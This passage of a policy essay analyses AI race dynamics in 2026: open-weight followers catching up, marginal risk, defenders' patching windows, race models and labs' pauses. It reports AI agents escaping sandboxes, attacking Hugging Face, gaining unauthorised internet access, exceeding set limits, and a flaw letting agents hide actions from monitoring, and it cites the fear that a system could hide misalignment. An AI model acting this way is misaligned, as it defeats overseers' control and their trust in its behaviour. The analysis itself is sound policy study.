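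K3's escape was milder than OpenAI's. K3 may be less inclined to break rules, or it may be worse at breaking into systems. It may also have had fewer chances to escape while anyone was watching. Suppose a leader monitors a million agent tasks and an outside firm monitors 50,000 tasks by a follower's model. If both models break out once in 50,000 tasks, the leader will find about 20 incidents and the outside firm about one, only because the leader monitored more tasks.

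Followers seem to get less scrutiny. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported their own incidents, whereas an outside firm discovered K3's. The joint British and American assessment of K3 covered what it could do when asked to attack something, which reveals little about what it does unasked. Once people run the weights on their own servers, an incident may never reach anyone who would report it. The evidence is too thin to say whether K3 is safer or more dangerous than the leaders' models.

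Even if followers' models behave exactly as the leaders' did, arriving later has some advantages. Every company now knows that agents look for gaps in a sandbox, and a one-way network block is easy to correct. Alignment researchers may have found better training methods by June, and a follower could adopt them if the leaders shared them.

Open weights also change the danger because the developer no longer decides how much autonomy the system has. Toh and Jain propose a scale of autonomy that runs from systems that only answer prompts to systems that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how they themselves run. Moonshot can test K3 at the bottom of this scale, and a customer can then run it at the top. Toh and Jain also argue that testing the original model gives little evidence about modified copies. Hardware costs limit how many operators can run K3 for now, but they don't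 need Moonshot's permission to do so.

The leaders meet new dangers first only while they are ahead. If they stop at capability level X because they can't control anything more capable, and the followers go on, a follower will be the first to run a system beyond X, with no earlier incidents at that level to learn from. If that follower is also less careful, the leaders will have left the most dangerous step to a less prepared developer. For anyone who mainly fears that an uncontrollable system would cause a single, irreversible disaster, this is a greater worry than followers repeating what the leaders have already survived.

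### Where catching up helps

Domination works differently, because a model that gives its sole owner great power over others gives much less once everybody has one. If only the leaders can break into any bank or ministry, they have power over other countries that they at least partly lose when a follower can do the same. Publishing a model spreads the ability further, to countries and companies that could never have trained it. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks of open weights very seriously, accept that keeping some models closed might concentrate a lot of power.

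A trailing developer may still catch up too late. If the leader could disable a rival's defences in the five months when it alone had such a model, a model published afterwards would not undo the damage. Equal models also do not guarantee equal power, because a country with ten times as much computing capacity can run ten times as many copies. The United States would therefore keep much of its advantage over China even if every American laboratory published its weights.

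If the leaders stay at X and the follower moves past them, everyone else may come to depend on the follower, particularly if it stops publishing its weights. If it keeps publishing them, domination is less likely but misuse is more likely, because each release gives power to criminals as well as governments. No single policy on open weights minimises both dangers.

### Marginal risk

An obvious defence for trailing developers is that their model can't make the world much more dangerous because a better one already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gave this kind of argument its standard form. It defines marginal risk as the extra risk that an open model creates compared with closed models or existing technology, such as a search engine. To estimate it, an analyst has to name a specific threat, establish how much of that threat already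 exists and how well current defences work, and then assess how much risk the open model adds and how easily defences could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on misuse had not done enough of this analysis to show how much risk open models added.

The method is sound, and it refutes many weak arguments against open models. A model that repeats what any library contains adds little danger, however alarming its answers look. But the result depends on what attackers can use, and they may not have access to a stronger model even if one exists.

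Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack that requires a model scoring at least 100 on some index. A closed model scores 105, but its safeguards let only 2 per cent of them through. A trailing developer then publishes a model that scores 100, and 400 of them can afford to run it. The other 600 still have a 2 per cent chance of getting past the closed model's safeguards.

| What is available before the release | People able to attack before | After | Added by the release |
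|---|---|---|---|
| The closed model, with safeguards | 20 | 412 | 392 |
| The closed model, sold to anyone without safeguards | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The guarded closed model and another open model scoring 100 | 412 | 412 | 0 |

The follower can use the better closed model as an excuse only in the second row, where the leader does not safeguard that model. In the first row, the follower's model gives almost 400 more people the means to attack, even though it is weaker than the leader's. That number grows as the leader's safeguards improve.

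Moonshot relied on a version of this defence in October, when it said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*). If the "absolute frontier" includes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected defenders, Moonshot could keep its word and still publish a model far more dangerous than any criminals can get now. A promise not to exceed what is already available *without safeguards* would be much stricter. China's government also seems to see some danger below the frontier. Its draft export controls from October would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict tools that use AI to find security flaws.

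The third row contains a better excuse, but it works only for a follower deciding alone. If Z.ai has already published an equivalent model, Moonshot adds no danger by publishing its own. But if both plan to publish in the same week, each can say that the other's release makes its own harmless, and together they give 392 more people the means to attack. Marginal risk is a good reason for one follower not to hold back alone, but not for rejecting a rule that binds both, because under that rule neither could count on the other's model being available.

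So far, the added risk from open models seems to vary a great deal by field. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so open models have already done serious harm there. They regard the added risk from the most capable language models as uncertain. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, an opinion column written a week after K3's launch, said that Chinese open models could not yet do much damage but might later. That was a reasonable view in July, but by September Anthropic's researchers were reporting that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself.

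The estimate should also include what a closed developer can do after a request gets through. Mint mentions that Anthropic recently detected and disrupted attempts to use one of its models for work that could support biological weapons. If the people behind such attempts switched to an equally capable open model, Anthropic would not see what they did with it. Because even one successful biological weapon could be catastrophic, the existence of a guarded closed model is a weak reason to release an unguarded open one.

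## What leaders and defenders can do before followers catch up

The value of a delay depends on what people get done before followers catch up. A software company can often fix a known flaw within weeks. Developing a new vaccine takes much longer, and nobody knows how long it will take to make very capable AI reliably safe.

### When the window opens

AISI describes the window in hacking, four to seven months in mid-2026, as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed models. Access matters because a hospital that can't use the leader's model, and hears nothing from anyone who can, can do far less in that time. AISI draws no conclusions about fields other than hacking.

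Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that society needs to adapt to the new risks AI brings. A year later, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposed in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* a strategy of adapting during the period before a capability spreads. She calls this period an adaptation buffer, a limited time when people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

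Toner argues that a government trying to permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading would have to watch more and more people, because any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to match every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until anyone with enough land is a suspect because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She therefore rejects permanent restriction but favours short delays, including leading developers' current practice of keeping their newest models closed.

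Toner's buffer can also open earlier than AISI's preparation time. It begins once people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, possibly before any model has it. If they foresee it w months before a leader reaches it, and followers trail by g months, defenders have

w + g months.

With a year's warning before the leading model exists, defenders would have 17 months to prepare, even if followers lagged by only five. Defenders may also start late. If the training date assumed earlier is right, Anthropic had Mythos for nearly two months before outsiders could start work, so a six-month lag would have left them little more than four months. Better forecasts, for example from trials of how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon, lengthen the window just as a delay does, and they don't require an agreement with Moonshot.

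### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of what defenders can do with a few months. In early April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

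In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Finding flaws was easier than getting them fixed, which requires someone to confirm that each flaw is real, write a report, design a repair (a patch) and persuade users to install it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. By May it had reported 530 serious flaws and knew of 75 repairs.

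The latest count, from Anthropic (2026), covers flaws of every severity found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports that maintainers received | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
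| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had thus patched about 12 per cent of what they had received. In May, Anthropic attributed the low number partly to the industry's convention of giving maintainers 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. That explanation has weakened. Anthropic had sent at least 1,129 reports by May, and maintainers had patched 629 flaws in total by November, so at least 500 of the early reports had gone more than five months without a known repair. Some of these reports will have been false alarms, because Anthropic sent them without an independent check, and Anthropic may have missed repairs that maintainers never announced.

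Outsiders trust the figures less than Anthropic does. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the company's refusal to release details a big problem and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public ledger about five months into the project. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but he found only 202 in the ledger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat his count. His findings make Mythos look less impressive and the defenders' position look slightly better, since fewer dangerous flaws are waiting to be fixed than the totals suggest.

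Anthropic reports that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, though that average presumably leaves out flaws nobody has patched yet. Finders then customarily wait about 45 days before publishing the details, to give users time to update. A single flaw that everybody handles promptly therefore takes around two months, well within a four-month lag.

At the current rate, defenders won't patch all the reported flaws before followers catch up. Between Garrity's check and 2 November, the number of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629, or by roughly 100 a month. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 reports would take more than three years, even if no new ones arrived. A patch also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic warns that its count doesn't guarantee wide installation, so these figures don't show how many users the patches have reached.

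Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than volunteer projects fix flaws reported by outsiders. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool based on a weaker public model, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. The difference seems to come mainly from staff and authority. An engineer at a bank can change the bank's code today, while an outsider who finds a flaw in a volunteer project has to wait for the volunteer to fix it.

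In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which may have matched Mythos in some respects, was out by 21 August. When Garrity checked soon afterwards, maintainers had received about 2,500 reports and fixed between 200 and 420 of the flaws, depending on which of Anthropic's counts is right. An attacker using GLM-5.3 still has to find the unpatched flaws. But while a few months were clearly enough for Mozilla to patch its software, they were not enough for much of the open-source software that Mozilla and everyone else depend on. For those projects, paying maintainers might help more than another month's delay.

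### Biology

In his July statement on open models, on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei worries that biology strongly favours the attacker. A capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, whereas defence would take several years even in the best case. He gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. He wants tests before release to establish how large the attacker's advantage is. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a similar fear. In the 80,000 Hours podcast *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he treats misuse by small groups as mostly manageable, except for biological weapons.

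Toner's proposals predate Amodei's statement but answer part of it. Governments can prepare much of the defence before they know which virus they face. They can screen orders for synthetic DNA, store protective equipment, extend disease monitoring, fund antivirals that work against many viruses and build vaccine factories. Toner says she isn't an expert and offers the list as a sketch. A government could probably buy masks within months, but a universal flu vaccine is still a research project with no delivery date. Screening DNA orders catches only attackers who need to place one, so it is a weaker defence than it looks if Amodei is right that widely available materials will be enough.

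Her more important reply is that the buffer had already started in 2025 for models that help novices make known pathogens. She thought so because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. A government that took the warning seriously then has had at least a year to prepare, even without counting the time followers take to catch up.

A five-month lag covers only 14 per cent of the three years needed to build a biological defence. It still spares the public some exposure, which matters a good deal when one attack could kill millions. But a pause that binds only the leaders doesn't give defenders enough time to finish, and anyone who accepts Amodei's asymmetry has a strong reason to want the same safeguards on followers' models.

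### Alignment research

Toner excludes loss of control from her argument about the window before followers catch up, because people have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools and none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Alignment researchers need time before any developer, leader or follower, builds a system that nobody can control.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment research. He wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's had been in July, but more capable, might take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If that is the critical level he has in mind, AI would reach it between March and September 2027. Five months of leaders-only restraint would delay that to between August 2027 and February 2028, while the extra year or two he hopes for would delay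 it to between March 2028 and September 2029.

The figures are closer if followers slow down too, as Kokotajlo expects China to do. On the most favourable estimate given earlier, which probably exaggerates the effect, followers would take about a year to close a five-month lag, which is the lower end of Amodei's range.

Kokotajlo doubts that even a year would be enough, and on 80,000 Hours he ridicules the idea of three months. After an incident like the one in July, a company can usually correct the fault it has seen. But a capable misaligned system might hide its misalignment until it no longer has to, in which case testing would not reveal the problem in time. He also expects developers to need several halts on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart a training run with a different design. Safe systems may also take longer to build. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough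 with only human researchers, but a few years might be with a very large number of trustworthy AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed.

These are one forecaster's judgements, and no experiment can confirm them yet. Even if they are right, a short delay is still useful. In five months a laboratory can close the gaps in its test environments, give outside evaluators time to settle in, and study the models it already has. Hardly anyone who worries about alignment claims that this would solve it.

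### Plans sorted by time

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested in 2025 that plans for handling dangerous AI should be compared by how much lead time a developer or government is willing and able to spend on safety. A company five months ahead gains only six weeks if that is all it is willing to spend, and only five months even if it is willing to spend a year.

Greenblatt is also one of the six authors of *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), a scenario from July 2026 that recommends one plan and sketches four others. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists all five. Arranged by time, with the figures for Plans B and C inferred from the lags measured so far, they look like this:

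| Plan | What happens to rivals | Time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| D, race to superintelligence | They race too | Whatever companies can spare while racing |
| C, "Burn the Lead" | They carry on, and the leader spends its lead on safety | At most the lead, so months |
| B, fight China | The United States sabotages other projects | The lead plus any delay the sabotage causes |
| A, coordinated slowdown | The United States and China verify each other's restraint | About ten years |
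| S, shut it all down | Everyone stops | No fixed limit |

A leaders-only pause is a version of Plan C. Export controls and action against distillation bring it somewhat closer to Plan B by peaceful means.

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, which it says delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Companies would publish how they train their models, and others would be free to catch up, because the project fears a few companies or one government owning all the most capable systems. Followers catching up ends the window under Plan C, but it is one of Plan A's aims, since nobody who catches up may then race ahead.

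Waiting also carries a risk, because chips accumulate during a slowdown. If the agreement collapsed after some years, Kokotajlo thinks developers might race with ten or even a hundred times the computing power they had when it began. Plan A would therefore have governments arrange for data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down. A five-month pause hardly raises this problem, since a stock of chips that doubled every year would grow by about a third in that time.

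The plans' main weakness is political. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo still expects roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe if it does. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, so a leaders-only step could be a starting point. Others dispute how much time is needed. Among the reactions Zvi collects, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that people working with AI would reach the right answers about alignment even under Plan A, and prefers a shutdown. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, a view that leaves little reason to spend even the five months.

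### Do short windows add up?

Each new dangerous ability gives defenders another window, but the same people may still be busy with the previous one. Suppose the leaders reach a new ability every six months, followers arrive five months after them, and defenders need eight months for the first set of repairs. If every later set also takes eight months, the public's exposure keeps growing. If defenders learn enough to make each job a quarter shorter than the one before, they eventually get ahead:

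| Ability | Leaders reach it | Followers reach it | Exposure if every job takes 8 months | Exposure if each job is a quarter shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 5 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Second | Month 6 | Month 11 | 5 months | 3 months |
| Third | Month 12 | Month 17 | 7 months | 1.5 months |
| Fourth | Month 18 | Month 23 | 9 months | None |

The benefits of successive windows accumulate if the work done in one still helps in the next. A patch for a single flaw helps very little with later ones, but a quicker way of testing and installing patches helps with all of them, as does rewriting old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of error. As an early sign of such learning, Anthropic reported that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Masks and disease monitoring would likewise help against more than one virus. But Toner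 herself is not optimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

The table assumes that the leaders keep training but withhold their models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If the leaders instead stop training for five months after reaching the first ability, the followers catch up, both groups reach the second ability in month 11, and defenders get no time to prepare for it before followers have it. A two-month stop would leave defenders three months. Unless followers also slow down, each month of pause shortens the next preparation window by a month, so for hacking it is usually better to keep the lead and give defenders early access than to pause.

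A leader that keeps its lead by training at full speed brings the uncontrollable system closer, so the lead helps with alignment only if the leader eventually uses it to pause, and it can use each month only once. Four three-month halts of the kind Kokotajlo expects would total a year. A five-month lead covers one halt and two months of a second. Even if followers then advanced at only half the leaders' pace, the leaders would need ten months at full speed to regain those five months.

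## Whether unbound followers make leaders give up their own commitments

Each month a leader pauses brings unbound followers up to a month closer. A leader that fears losing its place may therefore cut the pause short, or never promise one. If so, followers weaken restraint before building anything dangerous themselves. Theorists have modelled this fear since at least 2013, and companies have written it into their safety policies. The pauses of 2026, when nothing bound Moonshot or DeepSeek, give some evidence of how it affects leaders in practice.

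### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random ability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

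Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's working AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose every team knows every other team's ability, enmity is 0.5, the leader's ability is 0.9 and its nearest rival's is 0.7. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, for a score of 0.5. The rival could win by dropping its own safety just below 0.2. Its AI would then work about 20 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.2 to it. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI works 40 per cent of the time and each success is worth 0.5 to the rival, which also comes to 0.2. The rival therefore has no reason to cut corners.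 But if the leader were any more careful, the rival would do better by overtaking it. The leader's safety is thus

s = Δ / e,

where Δ is its lead over the nearest rival, up to the maximum of 1. In the example, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the lead would raise it to 80 per cent.

This formula includes only the nearest rival. If two leaders have abilities of 0.90 and 0.88 and a follower has 0.70, the lead that counts while the leaders race each other is 0.02, and the winner's safety is only 0.04. If the leaders merge, or make an agreement they trust, the follower becomes the nearest rival, the lead grows to 0.20 and safety rises to 0.4. In this model, a follower hardly affects the leaders until they stop racing each other, after which it limits how careful they can be.

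The abilities in these examples are invented. Averaged over all the abilities that chance might hand out, with µ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

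Extra teams and enmity both raise the danger in every column. The one exception is that extra teams can make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking (a large µ). With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five. In that setting only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

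Surprisingly, teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's ability, including its own. Once they know, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might sometimes do better to keep their progress secret, but add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches a less pessimistic result about knowledge of rivals. It models states that race to use a dangerous military technology and can trade its safety for performance. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close compete harder. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

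In July 2026, Fedasiuk claimed that Kimi K3 had cut the American lead to weeks. A few days later, British and American testers reported that K3 was well behind in hacking, which should have reassured anyone racing in that field. Reliable measurements of the lag could therefore make restraint easier if the lag turns out to be long.

### When second place still pays

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the race ends as soon as somebody wins, but AI companies go on selling models after a rival has passed them. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) allows for this. In its model, each firm keeps earning profits, which rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rivals' technology improves, and the danger to everyone grows as the frontier advances. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't reliably see whether the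 others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will stop first.

How much a leader risks by stopping depends heavily on the value of second place. In a race for a single prize, a leader that stops and is overtaken loses everything. But suppose the best model earns $1 billion a month and the second-best earns $600 million. If the leader stops for twelve months and a follower five months behind overtakes it, the leader spends the last seven months in second place, which costs it $2.8 billion, and it needs more time to regain the lead. A large company could survive that loss and might accept it to avoid a serious chance of disaster.

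*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the size of the prize as a variable from 0, where coming first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Most of the disagreement over followers is about where AI falls on that scale. People who expect the first superintelligence to settle the balance of power permanently will put it near 1 and see even a distant follower as a threat, while those who expect a long competition for customers will put it much lower.

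Copying has two opposing effects in the model. One is that a follower that can copy the winner loses less by coming second, which means lower enmity. In the formula for the leader's safety, lower enmity lets the leader take more precautions. So followers that expect to distil the next Claude, or to rebuild it within five months, have less reason to take risks to finish first.

But copying also breaks the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and a follower that builds the same system has a 50 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. Making the leader completely safe would raise that chance by only five percentage points, compared with ten if there were no follower. With three such followers, the gain would be little more than one point.

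Even a leader that cares only about the world's safety gains less safety from each sacrifice when careless followers are close behind. This seems to me the best argument that unbound followers undermine a leader's promise, because it doesn't depend on greed or fear of losing. But it has limits, because a disaster caused by the leader would come before one caused by followers, and precautions can spread along with capabilities if the leader publishes them.

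A follower that gambles would put more pressure on the leader than one that merely copies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a trailing state will use a technology before it knows how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, it waits unless it catches up with the leader. The danger arises when hostility is intense. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, as its title indicates, but an idealised game is weak evidence about what Moonshot's managers would do.

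### Competitor clauses in company policies

Anthropic used to promise to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other frontier developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February, ended that promise. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to follow those recommendations on its own.

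Anthropic's stated reason closely resembles the argument from copying. It argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters for society. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy, but it thought the situation likely and was preparing for it.

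*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, a company that admitted its model had crossed a threshold had to add very costly safeguards or even pause. This gave the company an incentive not to admit it, which would exist even if the company had no followers.

The possibility of careless rivals was known before the new policy. Holden Karnofsky led the work on that policy and explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the discussion there, one participant cites an older description of such commitments, which promised delay "if needed" with no exception if rivals kept going. The older description also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce universally.

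An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will keep to this delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for safety, it will match their precautions, and will delay its own work until it has. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

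A follower can release Anthropic from either of the first two promises. Both count a competitor that will "soon" have a highly capable model, even if it isn't at the frontier today, and the appendix doesn't say how many months "soon" means. If five months counts as soon, the promise that depends on a lead no longer applies when a follower is five months behind. If that follower is also careless, neither does the promise that depends on everybody else's precautions. Anthropic has therefore promised to delay if it is far ahead or if all its close rivals are careful, but not if a close rival is careless. An unbound open-weight developer is the most obvious example of such a rival.

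Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps an appendix on competitors. The level at which the first two promises apply may not be far off. In November the company activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, while the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

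If another frontier developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

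Whether a follower could trigger OpenAI's clause depends on what "frontier developer" means. The framework's capability levels are fixed, so under OpenAI's definitions a model that reaches one late is as dangerous as one that reached it early. An open-weight Z.ai model with serious hacking skills would fit the clause's description well if OpenAI counted Z.ai as a frontier developer. The clause is harder to trigger than Anthropic's in one respect, because the other developer's model must already exist. It may not last, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was revising the framework.

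Google DeepMind's framework, as of 2025, is the vaguest of the three. The company describes some measures as recommendations for the industry, because they protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them, and says its own adoption may depend on whether others do so. It doesn't limit "others" to leading developers, so a follower that reached a critical capability could presumably count.

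A follower could therefore give any of the three companies a reason to do less than it recommends or would otherwise require. These clauses permit a company to lower its safeguards but don't oblige it to, and what it does depends on the pressure it is under at the time.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI restrained itself first and most often. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and some smaller experimental runs waited longer.

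A separate slowdown began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards. This is the best example of a company following a written commitment against its immediate interest. OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause, although Anthropic and Google were close rivals and the Chinese developers were free to continue.

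In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause that The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts at 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and they found several ways to do it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

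Anthropic was slower to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* says that Anthropic argued in a report on 14 August that it would not need to pause if it followed its safeguards. On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In November it postponed pretraining for six weeks. Newsit's *Η Anthropic επιβραδύνει τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης των νέων της μοντέλων AI* reports that Amodei wanted more time for alignment, did not link the delay to any incident, and will extend it in January if he isn't satisfied with progress.

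| What the company held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking skills |
| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same, with stronger evidence of alignment needed first |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days, over on 1 October | A model's unauthorised internet access |
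| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release shelved | The model exceeded its authorised limits in tests |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Better alignment and security |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, up for review in January | More time for alignment work |

Anthropic had also withheld Claude Mythos from the public in April, though it began selling Fable to the public about two months later. Both companies continued their other research and product work throughout.

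These cases refute the strongest version of the claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold until 28 August, two weeks after its closest rival said it saw no need to pause. But the pauses were short compared with the followers' five-month lag. Two weeks is about 9 per cent of that lag, 11 days is 7 per cent and six weeks is 28 per cent.

No leader has yet had to decide whether to keep pausing while a follower caught up, so the pauses are little evidence of whether followers would make a leader break a longer commitment. They do show that leaders will give up a small part of their lead to fix a security problem of their own, even when followers are unbound.

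Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a pause ended because the work was done or because the company did not want to wait any longer. OpenAI says it restarted training after meeting its new requirements. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

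The direct costs seem to have been bearable. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that investigating the Hugging Face attack probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. The lasting burden is larger. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 per cent of the computing used by the work it monitors. This is a real example of the race model's trade-off between safety and speed, because a follower that skips such monitoring can spend that computing on its models.

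### Whom the leaders name

OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the Hugging Face attack, Astra's possible hacking skills and rapid progress in its own research. It named no competitor or country in its account of the pause, and it admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to verify alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public that summer, so some of that pressure probably came from investors.

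Freedman also thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. Competition for staff can push in the opposite direction and make a leader more careful, an effect the race models leave out. This pressure works mainly among companies that recruit from the same people, so an unbound follower in Beijing does little to weaken it.

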